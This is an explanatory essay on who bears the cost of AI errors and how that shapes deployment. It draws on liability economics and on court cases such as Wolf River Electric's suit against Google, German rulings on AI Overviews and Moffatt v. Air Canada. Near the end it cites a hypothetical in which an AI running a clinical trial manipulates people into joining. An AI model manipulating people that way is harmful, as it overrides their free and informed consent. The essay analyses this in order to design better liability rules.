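# Who bears the cost of AI errors, and how that shapes which systems are deployed first

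## The claim, the parties and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer search queries, screen loan applicants and write software, and they make mistakes in all three. The company that deploys a system may pay for a mistake through refunds, lost customers or damages. The loss may also fall on the person using the system, on an outsider who never used it, or on the public. Economists and lawyers have long studied who bears such losses from cars, drugs and pollution, because a firm that does not pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it.

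The same reasoning suggests that firms adopt AI first for tasks where others bear most of the losses from its errors. If this hypothesis is right, the AI systems in use are a skewed sample of those engineers could build, because firms deploy the ones that profit them. Economists call this a selection effect. This matters for alignment, meaning how far a system's behaviour matches what people want from it, because a system can suit its owner well and still fail the people it affects. The hypothesis has serious rivals, above all the view that AI spreads first where it works well and people can easily check its output.

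### One false statement and its cost

Around 2 September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company that sells and installs solar panels, found a false claim about their firm on Google. The claim, that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices, appeared in an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes above the ordinary search results. No such lawsuit existed, according to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the court papers with which the firm sued Google. The summary cited four sources, including the attorney general's notice of a case against solar businesses. That notice named ten parties, none of them Wolf River.

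A customer cancelled a $150,000 contract on 5 March 2025 after reading the claim. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the firm's chief executive alleged competitors had raised the claim in their own sales meetings.

Google is both the developer (the organisation that builds an AI model or system) and the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use on or for other people) of this system. In many other cases these are separate companies, for example when a bank runs a chatbot on a model it rents. What Google will pay for the error was still undecided in January 2026, when a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a filing deadline. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the decision.

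The users were the people who searched, and one of them gave up a solar contract, perhaps a good one, because of a lawsuit that did not exist. Users who distrust such summaries also lose time checking them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the cost of checking AI output before use from the cost of correcting decisions that rested on false output, and notes that both are hard to price because they are spread so thinly.

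Wolf River was the third party because it neither deployed the system nor chose to use it. The company, which was the plaintiff, estimated its damage at $24.7 million for 2024 alone and later gave a range of roughly $110 million to $210 million. Some of the lost sales presumably went to other installers, so Wolf River probably lost more than the economy as a whole did.

Society pays for the courts and also bears the loss when people can trust a search engine a little less. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

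### Terms

The *error cost* of a system is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it causes, whoever suffers the loss. If a search summary makes a damaging false statement about a business once in 10,000 queries, and the average damage is $5,000, the error cost is 50 cents per query. Accuracy figures measure only the probability of a mistake, not the loss. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that a Munich court held Google directly liable for similar falsehoods. It also cites an analysis by the startup Oumi that found AI Overviews correct 91 per cent of the time. In that figure, a wrong answer about a film's release date counts the same as a wrong answer about a lawsuit.

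The *firm's share* is the fraction of the error cost that the deployer ends up paying, through lost sales, refunds, damages, fines or insurance. If the search company in the example pays $500 of every $5,000 loss, its share is 10 per cent, which comes to 5 cents per query.

An *externality* is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price, like Wolf River's lost contracts. An *internality* is a cost that users impose on themselves because they misjudge a product or act against their own interest, as when somebody files a tax return based on a chatbot's confident but wrong advice. In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), the most a developer can charge is the value of using the AI minus the harm that users expect it to do to them. Harm that users expect to suffer therefore lowers the price without any court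 action. Harm to other people doesn't lower the price, and neither does harm that users fail to foresee. A firm can therefore bear much of the cost of visible, irritating errors but little of the cost of hidden ones.

A *false positive* is a wrong alarm and a *false negative* is a miss. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on document work in finance, including comparing the names in an investor's application with a reference list. Ahuja classes flagging an innocent client, a false positive, as an operational cost, and overlooking a listed one, a false negative, as a regulatory incident. The innocent client also loses time and perhaps the account. When the two errors harm different people, a firm that pays for only one of them can save money by tuning its system to make more of the other.

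Two legal rules strongly influence the firm's share. Under *strict liability*, the injurer pays for any harm it causes, so a company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the courts require, so a driver who took proper care owes nothing to the pedestrian he hit. Negligence is the dominant rule, Shavell writes, so victims bear a good deal of the harm even when the law works as intended. Strict liability does not guarantee that the firm pays for all the harm either, because a victim won't spend $200 on a lawsuit to recover $100.

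### Three claims in one

The hypothesis is really three statements, and each can be true without the others.

- ORDER: firms deploy systems earlier when their share of the error cost is low.
- AMOUNT: firms deploy more of these systems than the total costs, including everybody else's, would justify.
- CARE: firms correct errors less when other people pay for them.

ORDER can be true even if AMOUNT is false. Firms might first deploy the systems whose errors they can pass on, and those systems might still be worth having because users also get benefits they don't pay for. For example, if a free translation tool occasionally misleads a tourist, the firm's share of the harm could be near zero, but the tool could still do society more good than harm.

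Slow adoption does not refute AMOUNT. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that gains from more capable AI but also exposes itself to worse data breaches. Fear of breaches can make the firm deploy less than it would without them, but it may still deploy more than is best for society, because outsiders bear part of the harm. Deployment should therefore be judged by its total costs and benefits, including those to outsiders.

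In Shavell's standard model of accidents, AMOUNT can be true while CARE is false. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care each time it carries out an activity, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *h* the harm. The best level of care, *x\**, minimises *x + p(x)h*. Suppose the courts apply negligence and set the required care at exactly *x\**. The firm then spends *x\**, because spending less would make it liable and spending more would gain it nothing, so CARE is false. But each further use costs the firm only *x\**, while it costs society *x\* + p(x\*)h*, so the firm carries out the activity too often and AMOUNT is true. If proper care costs $2 per use and still leaves $3 of expected harm, a use benefits society only if it is worth more than $5, but the firm goes ahead with any use worth more than $2.

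The absence of lawsuits can make CARE true. In another of Shavell's examples, an accident does $100 of harm and is certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which cuts its probability to 1 per cent. Suing costs the victim $200, so no victim sues, the injurer spends nothing, and the loss is $100 every time. If victims did sue, expected costs, including legal expenses, would drop to $4. Many AI errors are roughly like this, causing a small loss to each of many people, although how many errors fit this pattern is an empirical question.

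Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach a similar result in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little instruction. Their "priced liability wedge" is the degree to which unchecked risk costs the deployer money. As this wedge approaches zero in their model, spending on checking falls to the lowest feasible level. They deduce this from assumptions about profit-seeking firms, and the deduction does not establish whether real firms behave this way.

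### Rival explanations

Four other accounts could produce the same pattern of adoption.

- Capability: firms use AI first for the tasks it does well.
- Cheap checking: firms use AI first where *verification cost*, the cost to a person of finding out whether an output is right, is low.
- Data: firms use AI first where they have plenty of examples to train and test it on.
- Light regulation: firms use AI first where no licence, approval or prohibition stands in the way.

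Capability alone probably doesn't determine which systems are deployed first. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organisation that gives a task to AI only if AI is cheaper after adding the risks of unreliability, rule-breaking and damage to reputation. The organisation may therefore choose a human for a task that AI can do. The model leaves open how large these risks are in practice, which we would need to know to test the hypothesis.

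The checking explanation is the most serious rival, and Catalini and colleagues put it forward in the same paper as their liability wedge. They observe that the first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. Ahuja's measurements give some idea of how much checking other work requires. Of 72 combinations of task, model and tool design, 57 got everything right in a single demonstration, but only 32 met a stricter standard that also required repeatable results, genuine citations and useful confidence ratings. Reviewers had to check all of the output from tools that stated no confidence, but only 49 per cent from tools that had to cite sources and state their confidence. Accuracy still played a part in 22 of the 25 failures, so capability and checkability are hard to separate even in a controlled test, and this one was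 small.

Regulation is only partly a rival explanation for which systems are deployed first. A fine for a harmful error fits the hypothesis, because it raises the firm's share of the cost. A licensing rule is a rival explanation, because it keeps a system off the market no matter who would have borne the cost of its errors.

Chat assistants don't help decide between the explanations, because all of them predict early deployment. These systems were capable, easy to check and lightly regulated, data for them was plentiful, and their makers bore the losses from few of their errors. Systems whose errors are hard to check and fall on somebody else are more informative. Automated screening of job applicants is a plausible example, since nobody sees how a rejected candidate would have performed. The hypothesis predicts that such systems are deployed early, while the checking explanation predicts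 that they are deployed late. The predictions are reversed for systems that are easy to check but whose errors cause losses for the firm.

### The ideal test

An ideal experiment would involve one AI system, one task and a large group of similar firms. Half the firms, chosen at random, would have to cover 90 per cent of every loss the system caused, and the other half 10 per cent. The harm from a given mistake, the initial error rate, the cost of checking and the rules on permitted use would be the same in both halves.

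If the 10 per cent firms deployed the system sooner, that would support ORDER. If they were slower to repair known faults, that would support CARE. Comparing the two halves would not be enough to test AMOUNT. Even if the 10 per cent firms deployed twice as much, the researcher would need a separate estimate of all the benefits and costs to tell whether either half had deployed too much or too little.

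Comparisons between systems have to hold the size of the harm fixed, because a firm responds to its share multiplied by the error cost. Suppose errors in an autocomplete tool cost 1 cent per use and the firm pays all of it, while errors in a medical triage tool cost $10 per use and the firm pays a tenth. The firm loses 1 cent per use on autocomplete and $1 on triage, so it may well launch autocomplete first, even though its share of the cost there is ten times as high.

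In practice, the harm an AI error causes and the deployer's liability for it rise together. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at closely related ones, notes that high-stakes uses bring liability and compliance duties as well as larger losses. A hospital may hesitate to use AI because errors could harm patients or because they could cost it money, and an observer can't tell which from the hesitation alone.

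Ordinary adoption data are of little help in choosing between the explanations. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores large American companies for each year from 2016 to 2025 and links the scores to company characteristics and financial results. In 2025, 21 per cent of the companies scored 4 or 5, and 67 per cent of those were technology firms. All the explanations fit that result, because technology firms have the skills and the data, often face light regulation, and in many cases sell products whose users bear the losses from errors. The scores also describe companies, whereas the hypothesis is about who bears the losses when a particular system fails. Firms also partly choose their own share of the losses. A company that wants to deploy a system can first write a contract that moves the losses to its customers, in which case its low share is as much a result of the decision to deploy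 as a cause of it.

Parts of the ideal test are feasible on a small scale. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gave mock jurors randomly chosen accident scenarios and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The experimenters then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. This is the right kind of comparison because the accident stayed the same while the list of possible payers changed. But the participants were mock jurors, so the design can help estimate a firm's share but cannot show how firms react to it.

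Without the full experiment, the available evidence is partial. Economic models show which of the three claims follow from which assumptions. Court rulings, contracts and insurance policies help establish the firm's share, which adoption surveys leave out, while surveys and usage records show when adoption happened. Comparing similar systems whose errors fall on different people is closer to a direct test, though such systems usually differ in other ways too. A change in liability law can serve as a natural experiment, one that researchers did not arrange but can use to estimate an effect, provided that little else changed at the same time. Laboratory and field experiments can assign at random who bears the losses, though the stakes are usually small. Audits of deployed systems are mostly relevant to CARE, since they can reveal which errors a firm has left in place and who was bearing the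 losses from them.

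## What economic models predict about the order of deployment

A firm that considers only its own profit deploys a system when its benefit exceeds its share of the error cost. If *b* is the firm's benefit per decision, *E* the error cost and *s* the firm's share of that cost, the condition is *b > sE*. Assuming for now that only the firm benefits, society gains only when *b > E*. A system whose benefit lies between *sE* and *E* is therefore profitable for the firm but leaves society worse off.

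Suppose systems A and B each bring the firm 10 per decision. A's errors cost 20 and the firm pays a tenth of that, so the firm earns 8 while society as a whole loses 10. B's errors cost 8 and the firm pays all of it, so the firm earns 2 and society as a whole gains 2. If the firm can launch only one system at a time, it launches A first.

The firm's gain is always society's gain plus the losses that the firm passes on, which is −10 + 18 for A and 2 + 0 for B. Making the firm pay more of A's error cost changes the order before it keeps A off the market:

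| Firm's share of A's error cost | Firm's gain from A | Firm's gain from B | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 2 | Launches A, then B |
| 45% | 1 | 2 | Launches B, then A |
| 60% | −2 | 2 | Launches only B |

At 45 per cent, the firm deploys systems in the right order, so ORDER is now false. AMOUNT is still true because the firm still deploys a system that does more harm than good.

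The example also depends on A and B being equally useful. If B brought in 20 per decision, the firm would earn 12 from it and launch it first, even if A's errors cost the firm nothing. A large enough difference in capability therefore outweighs any difference in who pays for errors.

### Sectors in the wrong order

This arithmetic leaves out time, and a firm with enough staff would launch both systems at once. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) adds time by modeling an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows beforehand whether the new technology will have disastrous uses, but every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come. If one does, the sectors using the technology suffer damage in proportion to how powerful it has become, and some of them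 can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

Economists compare firms with a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who counts everybody's gains and losses. The planner switches a sector to the new technology when

*αN − O > μλη [O/(r − g) + (δ − α)N/(r − G)]*

*O* and *N* are the quality of the old and new technologies, *g* and *G* are their growth rates, *r* is the discount rate, and *α* measures how well the new technology suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and *η* is the probability that the sector is stuck with the technology afterwards. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which permanently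 loses the old technology's output and suffers damage *δ* that exceeds what the new technology still produces.

As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and the planner allows the technology in sectors with increasingly large potential damage. Adoption is therefore gradual and can be very slow. Acemoglu and Lensman considered an example with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50 per cent chance of being stuck with the technology. Full adoption took about 40 years when the new technology grew at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years when it grew at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth lengthens the wait because the possible damage also grows faster, while a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits people can enjoy over the long future.

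A private firm follows the same rule, except that it counts only *γ*, the part of the full damage *δ* that it will bear itself. The firm's share is therefore *γ/δ*. As a result, firms switch too early and may switch in the wrong order. Suppose one sector could do damage of 2, all of which its firms would bear, and another could do damage of 5, of which its firms would bear 1. The planner starts with the first sector, but the market starts with the second because its firms would bear less of the damage themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman's own example is AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

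Firms do not always adopt AI first where they bear the smallest share of the damage, as the earlier comparison of autocomplete with medical triage showed. Acemoglu and Lensman also simulate a case in which the firm's damage is the square root of the total. The firm bears all of the damage where the total is 1, and half of it, or 2, where the total is 4. Firms still start where the total is 1 because they expect to bear less damage there, even though their share is higher. In this case, firms adopt AI in the same order as the planner would, but too fast.

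Taxing every sector at the same rate slows deployment in all of them but doesn't change the order, because firms with less to pay still go first. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a "regulatory sandbox" can change the order. In their version, sectors with low potential damage can deploy when they choose, while the others have to wait until a set date.

The model has two limits as evidence for the hypothesis. First, for most of the analysis, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology suits every sector equally well and leave out the cost of checking its output, so neither of the main rival explanations can affect the order. Second, the gap between when a firm and a planner would adopt comes entirely from lasting damage. If every sector could switch back (*η* = 0), the right side of the condition would be zero, and both would adopt at the same moment. The model leaves out everyday mistakes,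 which begin on the first day and end when somebody switches the system off, so *b > sE* is the better guide for those.

### The case for learning by using

Delay is less attractive if people can discover the harm only by using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model people learn about harms over time, whether or not anyone adopts AI. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which wider use makes people more likely to discover a hidden harm.

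Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it also does damage of 30 per period. The expected result in the first period is a loss of 2. But full adoption reveals whether the system does this damage. The planner withdraws the system if it does, and otherwise keeps it and gains 10 in the second period. The chance of keeping it is 60 per cent, so the expected gain in the second period is 6. Without discounting, the expected total is −2 + 6 = 4, so adopting at once is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

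If the adoption can't be undone, the same choice loses 2 in each period, or 4 in all. Gans finds that, in that case, a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should be more cautious than if there were nothing to learn. A mildly pessimistic planner may still want some adoption in order to learn from it.

Gans's argument mainly concerns how much AI to deploy, since it shows that adoption that looks too fast may be worthwhile as an experiment. It also suggests that it makes sense to start with systems that people can easily withdraw and whose harms show up quickly. Gans argues that laboratory tests are least useful where AI changes how people behave. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but have wider effects once everyone uses it.

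In this model, the learner is a planner who sees the damage no matter who suffers it. But if outsiders bear the damage, a firm has little reason to look for it and some reason to avoid finding it. Early deployment then causes harm without producing the knowledge that was supposed to justify it, unless a regulator, journalist or researcher collects the evidence.

### How much checking a firm pays for

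Catalini and colleagues model a firm that chooses how many AI agents to deploy and how much to spend on checking them. Let *L* be the amount of work the agents do, *τ* the degree to which they do what people intend, and *s(B)* the proportion of work that a checking budget *B* is enough to verify. Unverified, misaligned work then amounts to *(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L*. Each unit of it costs the firm *ℓ*, the "priced liability wedge". Taking the amount of work as given, the firm picks the budget that minimises the sum of two costs:

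*C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L*

*C(B)* is the cost of checking. At the minimum, a little more checking costs exactly as much as it saves, which gives the first-order condition:

*C′(B) = ℓ(1 − τ)L s′(B)*

If the agents do 1,000 tasks and get 10 per cent of them wrong, verifying one more percentage point of the work covers ten more tasks, one of which is bad on average. If an undetected bad task costs the firm $50, the firm will pay up to $50 for the extra checking. If it costs the firm $5, the limit is $5, and if it costs the firm nothing, the firm checks no more than it has to. Harm to other people enters this calculation only through *ℓ*.

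The amount of checking rises with the size of the deployment, because more work is at risk, and falls when agents are better aligned. Catalini and colleagues also consider many firms whose checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that help the other firms. Each firm pays the full cost of its own checking but counts only a fraction of the social loss it prevents, so all of them check too little.

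The result that checking collapses when *ℓ* is zero depends on leaving revenue out of the first-order condition. In the firm's full profit formula, revenue also depends on how much of the work is verified. If customers pay more for verified work, a firm with no liability will still buy as much checking as they will pay for. The collapse therefore applies to errors that customers don't notice or don't mind.

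This model explains how carefully firms check AI output more than which tasks they automate first. Firms in it use an agent wherever the agent is cheaper than a human worker, whether or not anyone can afford to check the output, so the cost of automation determines which tasks come first. Liability changes how much firms check. Besides Catalini and colleagues' point about cheap checking, the model predicts that, among tasks that are equally hard to check, firms will hire expert reviewers where failure is expensive for them, as in medicine or finance, and do without reviewers where the harm is spread thinly over many people.

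### Firms that cannot pay

If a court made the firm pay for all the harm, *s* would equal 1 and the gap would close. Existing law often makes firms pay for much less, and even a perfect rule has limits.

In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer decides whether to test a system on a few people, release it to everyone or withdraw it. If the developer must pay outsiders for all the harm the system causes them, once that harm occurs, its profit rises and falls exactly with society's gain, so it makes the same choices as a social planner. This holds only if the developer and society agree about the risks and the developer can pay.

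Disagreement about the likelihood of harm weakens the effect of liability even on a rich firm. A developer who thinks harm is a tenth as likely as it really is expects to pay a tenth of the true error cost. Full liability then affects its decision only as much as liability for 10 per cent of the cost would if it judged the risk correctly, even though it will eventually have to pay the full amount. Guerreiro and colleagues assume, rather than show, that developers are the more optimistic side. The assumption is plausible because people who expect a product to do great harm are less likely to build it.

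Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they put into it. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues represents this by capping the developer's payment at its sales revenue, so the developer ignores any damage above the cap. Suppose two systems each bring in 100 and have an expected error cost of 50. One does damage of 50 every time, and the other has a 1 per cent chance of doing damage of 5,000. With the cap at 100, the firm expects to pay 50 for the steady system, which is all of its error cost, and 1 for the risky system, which is 2 per cent. It therefore expects to earn 50 from the steady system and 99 from the risky one, and it launches the risky one first. A cap on liability can therefore produce the pattern in ORDER even where the law makes firms pay for everything they can afford.

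Shavell studied the same problem long before AI, in his work on "judgment-proof" injurers, who have too little money to pay a court's judgment. For example, a start-up with assets of $3 million might have a system that could cause a $10 million accident. A precaution costing $200,000 would cut the probability of an accident from 10 to 4 per cent and expected harm by $600,000, so the firm ought to take it. Under strict liability, however, the firm can lose at most $3 million, so the precaution saves it only $180,000 and it doesn't take it. Under negligence, the firm takes the precaution, because it would owe nothing if it were careful and face an expected bill of $300,000 if it were careless.

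Negligence therefore leads some firms to take care even though they are too poor for strict liability to influence. But, as described earlier, it also lets them run their systems too often. The careful start-up pays $200,000 per run, while the total cost, including the remaining risk, is $600,000. Strict liability would correct this if the firm could pay the damages. Neither rule produces the right levels of both care and activity in firms that can't, and the models imply that firms with few assets will be the first to deploy systems with rare but very large errors.

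Guerreiro and colleagues favour remedies that apply before harm occurs, such as compulsory insurance or mandatory testing followed by official approval. Their conclusions have changed between versions of their paper, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of them. In the January 2024 version, they found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome even when developers had limited liability. In the 2026 version, they found that testing followed by approval reaches the best outcome without any liability.

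Another idea is to charge firms extra for the accidents they can afford. Chen et al. model AI products that cause ordinary losses and, occasionally, losses too large for any firm to pay in full. Setting damages for ordinary losses above the actual harm can stop firms from giving the products too much autonomy. It does not give firms the right incentive to do research aimed specifically at the extreme risk, and regulation may work better for that purpose. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* similarly argues for punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe, so that the company pays for the risk as well as the harm. In the article's example, an AI system running a clinical trial manipulates people into taking part. Such a rule could make a firm pay before a catastrophe bankrupts it, but only if near misses happen first and someone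 notices them.

### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

When the developer and the deployer are separate and a client suffers harm, the law could make either one pay, and two recent models give different results about which is better.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) finds that the deployer using the tool should pay all the damages, as long as it judges the tool's accuracy correctly. Suppose a tool is worth 30 per case to a bank, but 10 per cent of its predictions are wrong and each error does 100 of damage to somebody else. The bank expects to pay 10 per case in damages, so it will pay at most 20 for the tool. If the developer can halve the error rate for 3 per case, the bank will pay up to 25, so the developer makes the improvement. The developer owes the victims nothing but still has the right incentive, because the bank deducts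 its expected liability from what it will pay for the tool.

The result changes when the bank suffers from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Obidzinski and Oytana model this as the bank overestimating the tool's accuracy. If the bank believes that the tool errs 1 per cent of the time with or without the improvement, it will pay 29 either way, so the developer can skip the improvement and save 3. The bank also puts too little effort into its own judgment. Making the developer pay part of the damages can reduce both problems under some conditions. A developer may also invest too much in accuracy if users overestimate how much an improvement will help them. Obidzinski and Oytana also note Hay and Spier's older argument for sharing damages, that the user may be too poor to pay.

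*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) drops the assumption that buyers can see accuracy. The deployer in its model is an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who chooses between a safe course and a risky one that may harm a client. An AI system gives the expert advice, which is sometimes a hallucination, meaning a plausible output with no sound basis. The expert can pay to check the advice, but checking catches only some hallucinations. If the expert is liable, the expert checks and chooses exactly as a planner would. But the developer then invests nothing in accuracy beyond what existing technology provides, because buyers can't see the investment and so wouldn't pay more for it, and the developer doesn't pay for the harm.

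If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability. Let *q* be the probability that the risky course is harmful and *H* the harm. In this model, an unreliable answer is no better than a coin toss, so a hallucination hides the danger half the time, and each unit of added reliability saves the developer *qH/2*. With *q* at 40 per cent and *H* at $10,000, one more percentage point of reliability is worth $20 per case. If the expert checks and catches half of the hallucinations, the same improvement is worth only $10. Better human checking can therefore lead to a less accurate system.

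De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should pay for errors only if this makes the expert check and the checking is needed, and that the developer should pay once the basic technology is accurate enough without checking. They differ from Obidzinski and Oytana mostly on whether buyers know how accurate the product is. A hospital that tests a tool on its own past cases before buying is closer to the user in Obidzinski and Oytana's model. A solicitor with a monthly chatbot subscription is probably closer to the expert in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

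Their model also contains a counterexample to ORDER. When liability moves to the developer, an expert with a valuable reputation may adopt AI less, despite bearing a smaller share of the damages. Such experts know that without liability they won't bother to check the system's answers, and that an unchecked mistake could still ruin their reputation, so they prefer to do without the system. Experts with little reputation to lose adopt more readily, as expected, and follow every favourable answer without checking it.

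### When buyers make the firm pay

The most serious theoretical objection to the hypothesis is that a firm can't escape the cost of its errors, because customers who suffer from them will pay less or leave. The firm's share as defined earlier already includes lost sales, so the objection doesn't change the condition *b > sE*, but it implies that *s* is much higher than legal liability alone would make it. In the example, the firm paid a tenth of A's error cost of 20. If the other 18 falls on buyers who foresee it, they will pay 18 less, the firm's gain of 8 will become a loss of 10, and it won't launch A.

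The argument works well for visible, repeated errors that harm the paying customer. A company whose coding assistant produces programs that won't run will soon notice and cancel. The price limit in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, described earlier, then has the same effect as full liability.

When the harm falls on third parties, a household can't protect itself by refusing to buy, because other people's use still exposes it to harm. The developer in the model counts only the harm it suffers itself. If it suffers as much as one household does, then in a population of a million households it counts about one millionth of the total harm.

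Buyers can also overlook harm to themselves. If a tool is worth 30 to its user but does the user 12 of harm, an informed user pays at most 18, so the developer bears all of the harm through the lower price. A user who is unaware of the harm pays up to 30, and the developer bears none of it. Guerreiro and colleagues find that internalities, the harms users unknowingly do to themselves, can separate the developer's interests from society's even more than externalities do. This is because the developer in their model bears a little of the harm that spreads through society but none of the harm from internalities.

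Rare errors are hard for even careful buyers to price. An error that costs the buyer $10 and occurs once in 20 uses has the same average cost, 50 cents per use, as one that costs $5,000 and occurs once in 10,000 uses. But a buyer who tries the product 100 times has a 99 per cent chance of encountering the small error and a 1 per cent chance of encountering the large one. Most buyers will therefore deduct the cost of the small error from what they are willing to pay, but won't know about the large one unless somebody pools the experience of many users and publishes it.

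When buyers can't tell verified AI work from unverified, careful firms can be driven out of the market. Catalini and colleagues warn of such a "lemons market" for AI work. Suppose verified work is worth 24 to a buyer and costs 18 to produce, unverified work is worth 10 and costs 5, and half the sellers are of each kind. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer the average value, 17. The careful sellers would lose 1 on every sale, so they leave, and the price falls to 10, the value of unverified work. Warranties and independent testing can prevent this if buyers trust them.

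Concern for reputation can deter some harms that prices don't. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the expert suffers when a client is harmed, even if someone else pays the damages, and a strong enough concern for reputation stops the expert from acting on advice known to be a hallucination. This works only if people connect the harm with the firm responsible. A patient knows which surgeon operated, and Wolf River could read Google's false statement on the screen. But someone wrongly rejected by an automated system can't warn others about it if they never learn that a system was involved.

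## What laws, court rulings, contracts and insurance say about who pays

Where prices and reputation don't make a firm pay for its errors, the law still might. Court rulings, statutes, contracts and insurance policies are the most direct evidence of how much of the cost the firm bears, because they set out who owes what after something goes wrong. A final judgment settles who pays, while a procedural ruling only lets a case continue, usually on the assumption that the complaint is true. A pending claim is only one side's account. Most of the well-known cases about AI errors are still pending or ended in a settlement.

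### Google's summaries in German courts

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" to people who typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The overview linked the publisher to unrelated companies that trick people into subscriptions. Its first source was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

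According to LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court's judgment against Google, the publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers filled in its online form. A similar summary still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

Google relied on the German rule that ordinary search engines have to act only once somebody reports an obvious violation. It argued that its summaries, like its links, merely pass on what other websites say, and that nobody had shown it an obvious violation. It also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI text blindly and can check the links.

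On 28 May the court held Google directly responsible. The summary used its own words and structure, and it made claims that none of the linked pages contained, so the publisher couldn't sue the owners of those pages. If Google weren't responsible, nobody would be. The court also refused to extend to summaries the leniency given to search engines. It reasoned that people need search to make sense of the internet but can manage without summaries. Google can also compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone.

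Under Google's argument about the links, users would have to check the summaries themselves. The court answered that a summary loses much of its usefulness if readers have to check every link. On that reasoning, users' failure to check is a weak excuse for the summary's errors. Google also argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it gave the court no evidence. Such evidence would have helped test the hypothesis by showing how much bearing a larger share of the cost of errors changes a firm's decision to deploy.

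The ruling itself cost Google little, because an interim injunction like this one is expensive only if the company repeats the error. It forbids Google to repeat particular statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each repeat. Google must also pay 80 per cent of the court costs. The court awarded no damages, so the publisher would have to bring and win another case to be compensated for any sales it lost in January and February.

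The burden of proof also affected the outcome. Google had to prove that its damaging factual statements were true, and customers' bad reviews didn't prove them, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The publisher lost over a less damaging statement, about working with a debt collector, because it had to prove that statement false. The ruling is not final, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google planned to appeal.

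A court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning in September, in a case described in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026). Google's AI Mode, the part of its search engine that writes full answers, had confused a doctor with another professor and attributed that professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to the doctor. The doctor complained to Google the same day. Google said it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter did not change its position. The court banned the statements less than four weeks after the doctor learned of them. It remarked that Google could have found the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

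This case fits CARE, the claim that firms correct errors less when other people bear the harm. The error was serious and easy to check, and Google left it in place after two warnings. But people go to court only when a firm has refused to help, so the case can't show how often Google corrects such errors on request.

German courts do not all agree on liability for AI search summaries. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, reports that a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results on 1 June. The court thought users understand the summaries as digests of other people's websites. A Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable in principle, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) notes that a related case from Hamm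 can go to the Federal Court of Justice, whose view lower courts usually follow.

### A refund from Air Canada

A Canadian small-claims case did reach a decision on the merits. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

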